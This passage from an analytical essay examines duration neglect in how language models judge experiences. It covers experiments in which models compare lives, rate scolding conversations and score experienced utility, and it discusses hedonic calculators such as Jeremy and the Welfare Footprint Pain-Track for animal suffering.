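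In a smaller exercise in the same paper, Abdel Haq and colleagues tested something close to temporal monotonicity. They took three pairs of stories, kept one life in each pair fixed, and changed only income and age at death in the other. Age at death ran from 59 to 95 in steps of four years. They put each combination to GPT-4o 50 times. The model generally became more likely to choose the changing life as it got longer, though less consistently in one of the pairs. This rules out little more than complete duration neglect in side-by-side comparisons.

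The experiment doesn't measure how much the ending matters, because each basic story always pairs the same cause of death with the same career, family and hobbies, and the analysis can't separate their effects. Abdel Haq and colleagues did add a phrase at random, but it described the person's good health in the years before the final illness, not the death itself. GPT-5.4 was more likely to choose a life with this phrase, while the effect on people was too uncertain to interpret.

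In a published summary of its reasoning about a sample pair of lives, GPT-5.4 mentioned "a sad end at 79 from pancreatic cancer" and chose that life anyway. Researchers could measure how much such an ending affects the model's choices by attaching the same death to several different lives.

The order of the two stories also affected the choices. When GPT-5.4 answered with a single letter, this effect was about five times as strong as in people and went in the opposite direction, so anyone who repeats the experiment should show each pair in both orders.

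### Where ratings and choices disagree

A model's rating is a number that a program can add to others, but it depends on the scale and on the rest of the prompt. Asking the model to choose between options requires no scale and shows which one it prefers. A series of choices can also show how much of one thing the model will trade for another.

Gpt-5-nano's choices between gambles differed sharply from what its ratings of outcomes would predict. When it rated gains on their own, its ratings rose in proportion to the amount raised to the power 0.16. If it chose by multiplying those ratings by the probabilities, it would take a guaranteed 20p over an even chance of winning £12, because 0.2^0.16 is 0.77 and half of 12^0.16 is 0.74. Instead, it took the gamble on 99.9 percent of trials in which the gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount, and on 0.2 percent of those in which it was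 worth less.

Some other models chose less sensibly. Gpt-4o-mini took the gamble on 54 percent of the trials in which the gamble was worth less. But Marks and Vollberg found that the amounts of money usually predicted a model's choices better than its own ratings did. The clearest exception was kimi-k2.5 when it was shown its earlier ratings. Even then, money predicted the choices slightly better once they allowed for differences between runs.

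Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that a model has one set of values for rating and another for choosing. Its ratings and choices may disagree because a choice puts two outcomes side by side and a separate rating doesn't. When the model could compare amounts, its ratings also became nearly proportional to them.

If the same is true of duration, a model could always choose a one-minute headache over an hour-long one and still give the two almost equal scores when it rates each alone. The choices would be right, but a hedonic calculation also requires an estimate of how much worse the long headache is, because it may involve weighing one person's long headache against many people's short ones.

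A tester can also use choices to measure how much weight a model gives to duration. The model chooses between sparing one person an hour-long headache and sparing several people a one-minute headache of the same intensity, and the tester raises the number of people until the model switches. A model that adds up the pain would be indifferent at 60 people, while one whose choices followed an exponent of 0.17 would be indifferent at about two. The answer could also reflect a view about whether it's fairer to spread pain among many people, so the tester should repeat the question with one person who has either the long headache or several short ones on different days.

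## Language models looking back on whole conversations

A conversation gives a model a longer episode to judge than a one-line description of a loss or a delay. It also divides into turns, so an experimenter can ask for a rating after each turn, much as the colonoscopy patients reported their pain every minute. The experimenter can later ask for a judgment of the whole conversation.

### Scolding with six different endings

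The closest machine counterpart to the cold-water study is a small experiment from September 2026 that began as a hackathon project. Llama-3.1-70B condensed some meeting notes into three bullet points, and the user then scolded it for eight turns. The experimenter wrote three versions of the scolding. Version A belittled the model's ability, B insulted it directly and C compared it unfavourably with other models.

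Each nine-turn conversation then continued for four more turns in one of six ways. The user apologised and praised the model, set an ordinary new task, complained about the output, complained about it more sharply, mildly criticised the model itself, or carried on scolding.

After every turn, the experimenter asked the model how it was doing at that point, from 1 (as bad as it gets) to 7 (as good as it gets). The recorded rating is the average of the seven possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, so it can be a fractional value such as 1.85. Later the model read two complete transcripts and chose which experience had been better to go through.

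Each wording had eight transcripts to compare: the six endings, the original nine turns, and the apology transcript with its turns reordered to end in scolding. That makes 28 pairs per wording and 84 in all. The model saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped, and the experimenter kept only the 55 pairs for which it chose the same transcript both times.

The ending made a large difference to these choices. An ending's preference score is the average probability that the model chose it across the stable pairs. Apology and praise won every stable comparison and scored 0.999, while continued scolding lost every one and scored 0.082. For Llama-3.3-70B, which judged its own set of conversations, scores ranged from 1.000 for apology and praise to 0.031 for continued scolding.

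### Which rule the choices fit

If we treat the rating after each turn as moment utility, we can check the model's choices against the rules from the earlier test.

In wording C, the ratings added up to 48.4 for the transcript that ended in apology and praise, and to 52.8 for the reordered version, which ended in scolding. The model chose the apology ending with a probability of 1.00, although by its own ratings the other transcript was better in total. The reordered version also had the higher average rating (4.1 against 3.7), since both transcripts have 13 turns. The model's choice conflicted with the sums in two of the three wordings.

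The other comparison, from wording A, sets the original nine turns against the same nine turns followed by four sharper complaints about the output. The longer conversation had the lower final rating, 1.29 against 1.85, yet the model chose it as the better experience with a probability of 0.82. A judge who considered only the final rating would have chosen the shorter one.

A peak-end judge would also prefer the shorter conversation. The longer conversation contains every turn of the shorter one, so its worst rating is at least as low. Its final rating is lower, so the average of the two is lower as well. If the ratings measure moment utility, none of the four hypothetical judges (totaller, averager, peak-end and last-moment) would make both of these choices.

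The wording A choice may also violate temporal monotonicity, because the model preferred a conversation with four more unpleasant turns, but this depends on which rating is neutral. Every rating is at least 1, so any added turn raises the raw sum, however unpleasant it is. If 4 is neutral, a turn rated 1.29 subtracts 2.71 from the total, and the longer conversation is worse unless the other added turns make up for it. The experimenter labelled only the ends of the scale, so the neutral point is a guess.

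One pair is weak evidence. In wording B, the model chose the longer conversation, which had the higher final rating, so its choice is consistent with judging by the last moment alone. In wording C, the model's choice changed when the labels were swapped.

The ratings may also be inaccurate. Someone reading the wording A transcripts might well think that a user who moves from belittling the model to complaining about a summary has become less hostile. If the choice reflects that impression, the ending did improve the model's judgment, and the rating of 1.29 did not capture the improvement.

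### What the experiment leaves open about length

The six endings all have four turns, so comparisons among them provide no evidence about duration. Only comparisons with the nine-turn original vary the length, and in most of these the extra turns also differ in content from the first nine. The closest test of length alone compares nine turns of mostly scolding with the same nine followed by four more turns of scolding, but the published results do not report this pair separately. The ending with continued scolding lost all its stable comparisons, so if this pair was stable, the model judged the longer conversation to be worse.

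An unstable pair could itself be a sign of duration neglect. A model that ignored length would rate 9 and 13 turns of similar scolding about the same. If it had to answer A or B, it might pick by position, and the experimenter would then discard the pair. Letting the model answer "equally good" would keep such cases in the data.

Giving weight to an apology isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Warmer water at the end of a trial doesn't change how painful the first minute was, but an apology is about the earlier scolding and may change what it meant. Reordering the transcript also changes the story, since the user now apologises and then starts scolding again. An ordinary new task is a closer match for the warmer water, because it ends the scolding without retracting it.

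The ending of a conversation also has two parts, the user's messages and the model's replies. To separate their effects, the experimenter combined three kinds of final user message (scolding, complaint, or apology and praise) with three kinds of reply (none, a delivered summary, or an admission of failure). Four models judged the results. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest average win rates when each part changed.

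| Part that changed | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Model's replies | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The two Llama models responded most to how the user behaved at the end, while Gemma and Qwen responded more to whether the assistant finally did its job. A result about "the ending" for one model may therefore not apply to another, even when both show a strong effect.

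### Experienced utility across 56 models

Richard Ren and colleagues used the same kind of backward-looking question on a much larger scale in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). They set out to measure the "experienced utility" of 56 language models. They took the term from Kahneman and defined it as the hedonic quality of an experience as it happens.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes how Ren and colleagues placed two finished conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them. The researchers then asked the model, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The conversations ranged from clerical chores and creative work to abuse and attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules).

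They turned the answers into scores with a Thurstonian model, which gives each conversation an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing conversation 1 over conversation 2 is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Center for AI Safety lists average scores of +0.70 for coding and −0.33 for tedious tasks. If both had a spread of 1, a model would choose the coding conversation about 77 percent of the time.

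Ren and colleagues ask models for what Kahneman called a retrospective evaluation, a judgment of a finished episode. He distinguished such judgments from the experience itself because people's judgments of a finished episode are a poor guide to what they went through. The models' scores could therefore be perfectly consistent and still follow the peak-end rule. Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7, with 4 marked as neither happy nor unhappy, but this rating was also retrospective, since it asked how happy the experience had made the model "overall". Across 42 models, the ratings and the choices had an average correlation of 0.47. Agreement between them would not rule out duration neglect, since both could be insensitive to length in the same way.

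One of their measures does come from inside the conversation. They gave models a tool for ending it, and models used the tool more often in conversations with lower utility scores, though Williams notes that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. A tester could vary how long an unpleasant conversation lasts and record the turn at which the model leaves. However, a model may also end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate.

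Unlike the rankings in Hendrycks and colleagues' dataset, the scores have a zero point, so adding them together makes sense. But each conversation gets one score, whatever its length. The published averages are grouped by content and range from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for attempted jailbreaks. Multiplying these averages by the number of turns would be a mistake, because each score is for a whole conversation and may already reflect its length.

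The Center for AI Safety also ranks models by an AI Wellbeing Index, the share of interactions that do not produce a confidently negative experience. The index therefore counts a two-turn exchange and a 200-turn exchange equally. Suppose a model has 90 pleasant conversations of two turns and 10 miserable ones of 200 turns. Its index is 90 percent, although 92 percent of its turns belong to miserable conversations. It is reasonable to measure how often things go badly, but the index doesn't measure how much bad experience there is.

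### Adding across experiences and within them

Ren and colleagues also had models compare bundles of options, which tests whether the sizes of the scores mean anything beyond their order. Suppose four conversations score 4, 2, 1 and 0. The best and worst together total 4 and the middle two total 3, so the first pair should win. If the scores were 4, 3.5, 1 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but the middle two would total 4.5 and should win instead. If a model's choices between bundles match these sums, the gaps between its scores are meaningful. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, the results suggested that models' preferences have this structure.

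That is encouraging for a hedonic calculation, which has to add up many separate experiences, but it does not show that a model adds up the moments within one experience. A judge could pass a bundle test and still neglect duration completely if it scored every episode by the peak-end rule and then added the scores. In the earlier examples, episode A was 60 seconds of pain at 8, and C was 120 seconds of the same pain. This judge would score a bundle of two separate A's as 16 and C as 8, although both contain the same amount of pain.

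Fredrickson and Kahneman's argument from separate injections to continuous pain depends on the same step. A model may add up separate pains but not the moments of a continuous one. Testers could check this by asking it to compare two separate A's with one C. A model that adds up the pain in both cases would score each option at 960.

A small experiment found mixed evidence that ratings of individual tasks add up to the rating of a sequence, even when the tasks are separate. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a list of 12, which included designing a deep-sea creature, writing a guide to making a deadly opioid, and doing nothing. They then chose between sequences of two tasks. The experimenter fitted ratings to the choices with the logistic formula that reward models use, setting "do nothing" at zero.

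The rating of a sequence rose with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, so the models' preferences were partly additive. But a straight line fitted to GPT-5 mini's results predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of fairly neutral ones. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If the ratings measured pleasantness, this would violate temporal monotonicity, since two tasks that are each better than nothing should not be worse than nothing together.

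There are more ordinary explanations. A person might happily write one poem but prefer a rest to writing two, because the second takes effort and brings less satisfaction. The models were also choosing what to do next and never carried out the tasks, so their choices were not retrospective evaluations. The scale was also unstable, since the sizes of the ratings for single tasks changed considerably when the experimenter let the models reply freely instead of forcing a structured answer. All the choices between sequences came from the structured format.

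### What a model's report of happiness may be

Williams doubts that the answers in Ren and colleagues' study reveal anything that works like pleasure or pain. A model may prefer one conversation without being in a state that functions as pleasant. It may be judging which conversation was more valuable, or forming a belief about how the assistant in the transcript would feel. It may also be playing a part, since asking which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy.

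Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of 12 models. It predicted choices with 82.9 percent accuracy, almost as well as the scores fitted to those choices (84.6 percent), so the information is present before the model answers. Williams replies that Ren and colleagues did not alter this activity to see whether the choices changed, and that a preference or a belief would also show up in that activity.

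The scolding experiment gives some support to these doubts. The experimenter reworded the backward-looking question to ask about the model itself, the user, or the assistant's performance. Llama-3.1-70B gave stable answers to all the versions for 31 pairs of transcripts, and in each pair it chose the same transcript whichever version it was asked. Other models, judging transcripts of conversations they had not taken part in, agreed with it on 122 of the 131 comparisons where both gave stable answers. We would expect these results if the models were assessing how well a conversation went rather than recalling how it felt.

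For duration neglect, the objection matters less than it might seem. Readers of Diener and colleagues' biographies neglected the duration of the fictional woman's happiness even though they felt none of it themselves. A welfare estimator's judgment can likewise be biased whether or not the model feels anything. Role-play could even make the human pattern more likely, because a model playing someone who looks back on a bad day would draw on how people describe bad days.

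How much weight the end of a conversation should get depends on how the model interprets the question. If it is choosing which user it would rather meet again, an apology at the end is useful evidence about the next conversation, and the number of earlier insults may matter less. If it is judging the quality of the assistant's work, the final summary deserves most of the weight. It has to count every turn only if it is judging how good or bad the whole experience was.

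*Do bots feel bad?* proposes a test that could help distinguish role-play from something more stable. Researchers can push a model's internal activity towards different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent, and see whether its apparent pleasures change. The same method would show whether how a model weighs duration depends on the character it is playing. If the duration exponent were 0.2 for one character and 0.9 for another, no single exponent would describe the model.

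### Ratings that drift from turn to turn

One response to these problems is to add up ratings from each turn instead of asking for an overall judgment. This works only if the ratings measure how the model is doing at each point, and *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that they do.

The researchers generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. At every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. They also measured the same four states with probes, which are directions in a model's internal activity that separate, for example, happy responses from sad ones. They kept the questions and answers out of the conversation so that one rating could not influence the next.

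Over the ten turns, the average ratings of all four states rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points, but the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. The ratings therefore suggest that later turns were slightly better than early ones, while the probes suggest the opposite. If the ratings are added up, such a drift could distort the total more in longer conversations, even if nothing in the conversation had become better or worse.

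Asking the question also changed the probe readings. Martorell and Bianchi compared the reading at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with the reading at the start of its next ordinary reply. The typical difference was 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous response produced a difference of the same size. The ratings correlated much more strongly with probe readings taken after the question than with those taken before it. Where the relationship was clearly positive, the later readings explained 13.6 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.0 percent for the earlier ones.

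This resembles Ariely's finding that running ratings changed how people later judged pain, but the problem is different. In people, the rating alters the memory of the episode. An experimenter can avoid this with a language model by asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation, as Martorell and Bianchi did. Even then, the rating reflects the state that the question produced, which may not be the state the user wanted to measure.

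The probes are not a perfect standard either. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, a judge model identified which response better expressed the intended state with a median accuracy of 82 percent. This shows that the probes capture how the model expresses happiness, but not that they measure its welfare. All eight models are far smaller than the leading systems, although the match between ratings and earlier probe readings did not improve with size among them.

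Adding up a model's ratings over a conversation may give the wrong total even if each rating is accurate. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing. If each rejection leaves the model in a worse state for the rest of the conversation, the total should include that lasting effect. But a model asked how it is doing may instead rate the whole conversation so far. Suppose three rejections are equally unpleasant, at −1 each, and the model reports −1, −2 and −3. The reports add up to −6 instead of the correct −3, because they count the first rejection three times and the second twice.

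In the scolding experiment, the same turns in two different orders produced totals 4.4 points apart, so the ratings depended on earlier turns. To distinguish a lasting effect of earlier turns from a cumulative rating of the conversation, a tester could ask two questions at each turn, one about the latest message alone and one about the conversation so far. Only the answers about single messages might then be suitable for adding up.

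## Systems that multiply intensity by duration explicitly

Adding up a model's ratings turn by turn is one case of a more general remedy, in which a person or a model supplies the intensities and durations and a program multiplies them. Duration neglect can still enter through those numbers, or because the program has no input for duration, as in the best-known early example.

### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that carries out Bentham's hedonic calculation and recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure. The full calculation adds up intensity × duration × probability for everyone the action affects, with intensity perhaps ranging from −2 to 2 and duration measured in hours or days.

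As built, Jeremy has simpler inputs. For each person, the user chooses one of five rough amounts of pleasure or displeasure, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and one of three likelihoods: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the amount by the likelihood and adds up the products. It has no separate input for duration, so users have to allow for duration when they choose the amount.

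To see what can go wrong, suppose two flatmates have a humming fridge. Repairing it would take an hour of loud drilling, which both would find very unpleasant. Leaving it would mean another 100 hours of humming, which both would find somewhat unpleasant. Each outcome is very likely if they choose it.

| | Repair the fridge | Leave it humming |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy, per person | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
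| Jeremy, both people | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Full formula in hours, both people | −3.2 | −160 |

Jeremy recommends leaving the fridge alone, while the full formula strongly favours the repair. The flatmates could get the right answer from Jeremy by treating "amount" as a total and entering −2 for the hum and −1 for the drilling. But the scale still couldn't show that the hum is 50 times as bad in total, because its largest amount is only twice its smallest nonzero amount. Suppose ten neighbours would hear the drilling and only one person hears the hum. With amounts still entered as totals, Jeremy scores the repair at −8 and the hum at −1.6, and again recommends leaving the fridge alone. The full formula gives −16 and −80, which still favours the repair.

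Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, since it can do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action. They add that it must have the data a person would need, but Jeremy's input screen doesn't collect all of it. Their later program MedEthEx, which advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, has a similar limitation because it combines the intensity of a benefit or harm, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level between −2 and 2.

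### The Pain-Track

One method from animal-welfare research keeps duration separate from intensity. It starts with a Pain-Track, which the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Technical Definitions* describe as a notation with time on the horizontal axis and intensity on the vertical. The institute estimates how much animals suffer, mainly on farms, and uses "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and boredom.

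The vertical axis has four categories. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, in *Cumulative Pain*, define them mostly by how far the pain disrupts an animal's life:

- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time.
- Hurtful pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It can still eat and forage, but it stops playing.
- Disabling pain takes priority over most other behaviour and prevents all enjoyment.
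- Excruciating pain is so extreme that an animal would not normally tolerate it even for a few seconds.

Each category refers to how bad the pain is at one moment. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a word such as "severe" can mean that a condition is intense, lasts a long time or affects many animals. Avoiding the word makes an estimator less likely to count the pain's length in both intensity and duration, or in neither.

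The institute's published example is the castration of male piglets without pain relief. A worker restrains the piglet, cuts the scrotum with a scalpel and removes the testes by tearing the tissue or cutting the spermatic cord. Researchers divide the experience into segments of fairly steady pain, then collect evidence about each one. The evidence includes the density of pain receptors in the tissue, the piglet's posture and cries, the usual course of inflammation and the dose of painkiller needed to relieve the pain.

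The researchers compare each piece of evidence with the definition of each category and mark it as consistent, inconsistent, unclear or enough to rule the category out. They use these marks to assign each category a probability. If two categories fit equally well, each might get 40 percent. If there were no evidence, each of the four categories would get 20 percent, and so would no pain. The probabilities reflect both uncertainty about the right category and real differences between animals, because the available data rarely allow researchers to separate the two.

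The rest is arithmetic. If segment s lasts d(s) hours and the pain has probability p(s, c) of being in category c, the expected time in that category is

H(c) = Σ d(s) × p(s, c), summed over all segments.

The institute calls the four results Cumulative Pain. The figures below are invented to show the calculation and are not the institute's estimates for piglets.

| Segment | Length | Annoying | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
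|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.05 hours | 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| First hours | 4 hours | 0 | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Healing | 80 hours | 50% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative Pain | | 40 hours | 25.6 hours | 2.42 hours | 0.03 hours |

The 80 hours of healing are five days of 16 waking hours, because the piglet estimates leave out eight hours of sleep a day. If healing took ten days, this segment would contribute twice as much to each category. Adding a mild last day can't reduce the total, so the calculation respects temporal monotonicity.

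Alonso and Schuck-Paim note that many people find suffering at the end of an animal's life more ethically concerning than the same suffering earlier, and that users could still choose to allow for this in a Pain-Track by weighting the durations. That weight would at least be visible in the calculation, unlike the extra weight a judge gives to endings when following the peak-end rule.

### What the language model estimates

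Hedonic-Track is a customised version of ChatGPT that drafts Pain-Tracks. A user enters a short description, such as "surgical castration in piglets", and the model proposes the segments, their lengths, the relevant evidence and the probability of each intensity. Only the last step, converting the completed table into hours at each intensity, is pure calculation that anyone can check in a spreadsheet.

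A model trained on correct answers might be more reliable, but nobody has a set of known feelings to train it on, because no method gives direct access to feelings. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, in *Can AI power the Global Mapping and Quantification of Animal Suffering?*, contrast this with AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a large set of known shapes. Without known feelings to check against, the tool's estimates can only be compared with those of researchers.

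Alonso and Schuck-Paim compared the tool's estimates with researchers' estimates for piglet castration. The tool's average estimates fell within the researchers' range of uncertainty for every category except Annoying pain. Single runs were less reliable. In ten runs, three estimates of Excruciating pain and five of Disabling pain did not overlap with the researchers' estimates. Alonso and Schuck-Paim therefore advise averaging about ten runs before using the results in a decision.

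This is encouraging but limited evidence. The tool's developers made the comparison, and it covers one procedure, for which the model may have seen published estimates. Averaging ten runs reduces random variation but would not remove duration neglect if the model underestimated long periods in every run. Agreement on hours per category also doesn't show that the profile is right, since a segment with half the correct duration and twice the correct probability gives the same number of hours.

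The mismatch on Annoying pain may matter more than it seems, because it could be a sign of duration neglect. In the invented example, all 40 hours of Annoying pain come from the healing period, and we would expect a model with duration neglect to underestimate the length of a long, uneventful recovery. The mismatch could also have other causes, such as difficulty in telling Annoying pain from no pain.

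The Welfare Footprint Institute is now more cautious about the tool. Its *AI assisted tools* page tells users to treat the results as drafts and hypotheses, not validated estimates, and to have experts review them before any important decision. It also tells anyone who combines several runs to report the median and the range.

A vague profile can also produce the opposite error from duration neglect. If the model gave Excruciating pain a probability of just 1 percent during the 80 hours of healing, it would add 48 minutes to that category, compared with 1.8 minutes from the surgery. Multiplying by a long duration makes the 1 percent, which a reader might dismiss as a small hedge, the main source of the worst pain in the estimate.

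### Why there is no single total

Cumulative Pain consists of four separate amounts of time, one for each intensity of pain, so it is not yet total utility. To combine them, someone has to decide how many hours of Hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of Disabling pain, and so on. In an essay on these weights, Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton write that the weights are orders of magnitude more uncertain than the duration of a pain or the share of animals affected.

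Their illustration gives an animal ten minutes of pain in each category. They count a minute of Excruciating pain as 10 to 1,000 minutes of Disabling pain, and give the two milder categories much smaller weights. The total then ranges from under two hours to 167 hours of Disabling-equivalent pain, and roughly nine-tenths or more of it comes from the ten Excruciating minutes. A small error in the length of the worst segment would therefore change the total more than a large error in the length of a mild one.

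Evidence from people does little to narrow the range. Schuck-Paim and colleagues cite a study in which patients with postsurgical or cancer pain judged how bad different levels of pain were. If the worst pain in the study counts as Disabling, then Disabling pain was about 500 times as bad as the mildest pain for the surgical patients and about 94 times as bad for the cancer patients.

Duration neglect can also distort the intensity weights. In another study they cite, women who were in labour or had recently given birth preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10. Schuck-Paim and colleagues infer that pain at 10 is more than twice as bad as pain at 5, which follows if the women counted duration in full. But a woman who partly neglected duration could make the same choice even if pain at 10 were exactly twice as bad. With a duration exponent of 0.2, for example, two hours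 at 5 scores only 5.7, against 10 for the single hour. Weights based on such choices could make intense pain count for too much compared with long, mild pain, and multiplying by the correct number of hours would not fix this.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues recognise a related problem in surveys that ask people to compare the worst pains of their lives, because the peak-end rule can affect how people remember those pains. They don't apply this concern to the labour study, where the women's preferences between two described options could reflect duration neglect even if their memories were accurate.

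The institute reports the categories separately because it sees no empirical basis for choosing the weights needed to combine them. It regards the choice between a brief agony and months of aching as partly a value judgment, which a single total would hide. Separate figures are also easier to understand, since most people can imagine ten minutes of Excruciating pain but not ten hours of "Disabling-equivalent" pain. Someone who cares most about preventing the worst suffering can look at that category alone.

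A user choosing between two farming systems can calculate the intensity weight at which the decision would change. The Welfare Footprint Institute gives the example of one system that causes a bird 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain and another that causes 5 hours of Disabling pain. The two are equally bad if Disabling pain is 200 times as bad as Hurtful pain. Anyone who thinks 200 is too high should judge the first system to be worse.

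This method doesn't require an exact weight, but it still depends on the durations. Schuck-Paim and colleagues estimate that the average broiler chicken suffers about 54 hours of Disabling pain from lameness, and about 70 seconds of Excruciating pain at slaughter if the electrical stunning is set to limit damage to the carcass. Counting these two categories alone, we would find that ending lameness prevents more suffering than better stunning unless Excruciating pain is nearly 3,000 times as bad as Disabling pain. If a language model drafted the lameness profile and made it ten times too short, this threshold would fall to about 280. Someone who believed the true ratio was 1,000 would then wrongly choose better stunning over ending lameness.

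### Whether summing a profile removes duration neglect

If the record states how long each part of an episode lasted, adding up the profile outside the model removes duration neglect from the judgment, because a program does the adding that Varey and Kahneman's subjects failed to do. If the model has to guess the lengths, duration neglect can enter the profile through those guesses.

In the earlier formula, k = m × w, summing outside the model sets w, the weight given to length, to 1. The exponent k then equals m, so it depends only on how the model judges length. If the model can copy "two hours" from the record, m should be 1. If it has to estimate how long a wound takes to heal, m could be lower, and the total would then be too small for the longest episodes.

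A model might also leave out a long period of pain. Accounts of an operation usually include more detail about the surgery than about the following week, so a model trained on them might end the profile too early. Without the healing segment, the invented Pain-Track above loses all of its Annoying pain and 24 of its 25.6 Hurtful hours, while the hours in its two worst categories stay the same.

The intensities are open to bias too. When a model rates the parts of an episode after reading the whole record, a mild ending could lower its ratings of what came before. This bias does less harm to a sum than to a single overall judgment. In the earlier examples, episode A was 60 seconds of pain at 8, and B added 30 seconds at 5. If the milder ending led the model to rate B's first minute at 6 instead of 8, B's total would fall from 630 to 510, which is too low but still above A's 480. The sum would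 rank the two episodes wrongly only if the model rated that minute below 5.5. The peak-end rule ranks them wrongly even when every rating is accurate.

Compressed ratings are harder to deal with. Language models' ratings of money varied far too little when each amount came in its own prompt, and their ratings of pain may too. If a model rates pain of intensity 8 as a 6 and pain of intensity 2 as a 4, one hour of the first totals 6 and two hours of the second total 8. The true totals are 8 and 4, so the long, mild pain counts for too much. The institute's categories may help, because a model can compare a description with a written definition instead of choosing a number freely, but it could still choose the wrong category.

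A profile has the advantage that people can check parts of it. For hens whose broken keel bone (part of the breastbone) heals completely, Alonso and Schuck-Paim assume a healing period of 2 to 12 weeks, based on X-ray studies. The range is wide, but a model's estimate of three days would be plainly wrong, and a researcher could correct that one entry and recalculate. A single score of 60 out of 100 for the whole injury doesn't show what duration the model assumed.

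Someone using this remedy should take lengths from records or published data where possible, and ask the model only for intensities. If the model has to estimate lengths, it should do so in a separate prompt, and the user should check that the segments cover the whole episode. To test the model, the user can double the stated length of a steady pain and ask for a new profile. The total should also double. If it doesn't, the user can see from the profile whether the model changed the length or the intensity.

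## What the errors would do to a hedonic calculation

Calling duration neglect an error assumes that the correct value of an episode is the sum of its moment utility over time. Kahneman and colleagues defend that standard by proving that anyone who accepts a few conditions must rank episodes by such a sum, so a critic has to say which condition to reject. Kahneman and colleagues apply the result only to cases where someone has already decided to compare outcomes by how they feel.

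### When episodes should be ranked by their total

The proof starts from a complete record of moment utility. It assumes that the rating scale keeps the same meaning throughout and that an hour counts the same whenever it happens. The table lists the conditions by short names.

| Condition | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral time | Adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant leaves the total unchanged | The scale has a true zero, and time has no value apart from how it feels |
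| Improvement | Making a moment better never makes the episode worse | The ratings capture everything that matters about a moment |
| Replacement | Swapping part of an episode for a part that is better on its own makes the whole better | A stretch with given ratings is worth the same whatever comes before or after it |
| Equal shifts | Raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time keeps them in the same order | A one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale |
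| Addition | The total for two joined episodes is the sum of their separate totals | Totals have sizes as well as an order |

Kahneman and colleagues show that neutral time, improvement and replacement, with a technical assumption about continuity, lead to ranking episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never falls as u rises and gives a neutral moment the value 0. The function lets a judge hold that pain at 8 is ten times as bad as pain at 4, or only twice as bad. It can't change how length counts, because time enters only through dt. If equal shifts holds along with neutral time and improvement, v drops out and the ranking follows the plain integral of u.

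Replacement applies to ratings of moments, which must include any fatigue, dread or relief left over from other moments. It looks false if applied to events, because whether someone would enjoy a strenuous afternoon walk more than a book depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues accept this, but answer that the effect of the morning should already show in how each minute of the afternoon feels.

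A peak-end judge violates the neutral-time condition. A minute of pain at 8 scores 8, but adding a painless minute lowers the score to 4. It also violates the replacement condition. Pain at 8 followed by pain at 5 scores 6.5, which is milder than steady pain at 7. Adding the same stretch of pain at 3 to the end of both changes the scores to 5.5 and 5, so the first now rates as worse.

A low duration exponent does less obvious damage. For steady pain of one intensity, T^0.2 rises with T, so the judge still ranks episodes correctly. But a hedonic calculation also adds scores across episodes and people, which requires the score for S + T hours to equal the score for S hours plus the score for T hours. If this always holds and longer pain never scores lower, the score must be proportional to time, so the exponent must be 1.

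### Long pain counts for too little

If one hour of a pain scores 1, the next table shows what 2,400 hours (100 days) of the same pain would score under different exponents. The figures here and in the following examples are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

| Duration exponent | Score for 2,400 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 |
| 0.9 | about 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 1 |

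With an exponent of 0.2, near the top of the range that the human experiments suggest, the score is about 500 times too low. An exponent of 0.9 would look nearly perfect in a test that only doubled the length a few times, but the score would still leave out more than half of the pain.

Suppose a clinic can spare either one patient the 100 days of pain or five patients one hour each. With an exponent of 0.2, the 100 days count as 4.7 and the five separate hours as 5, so the clinic would spare the five patients, preventing five hours of pain instead of 2,400.

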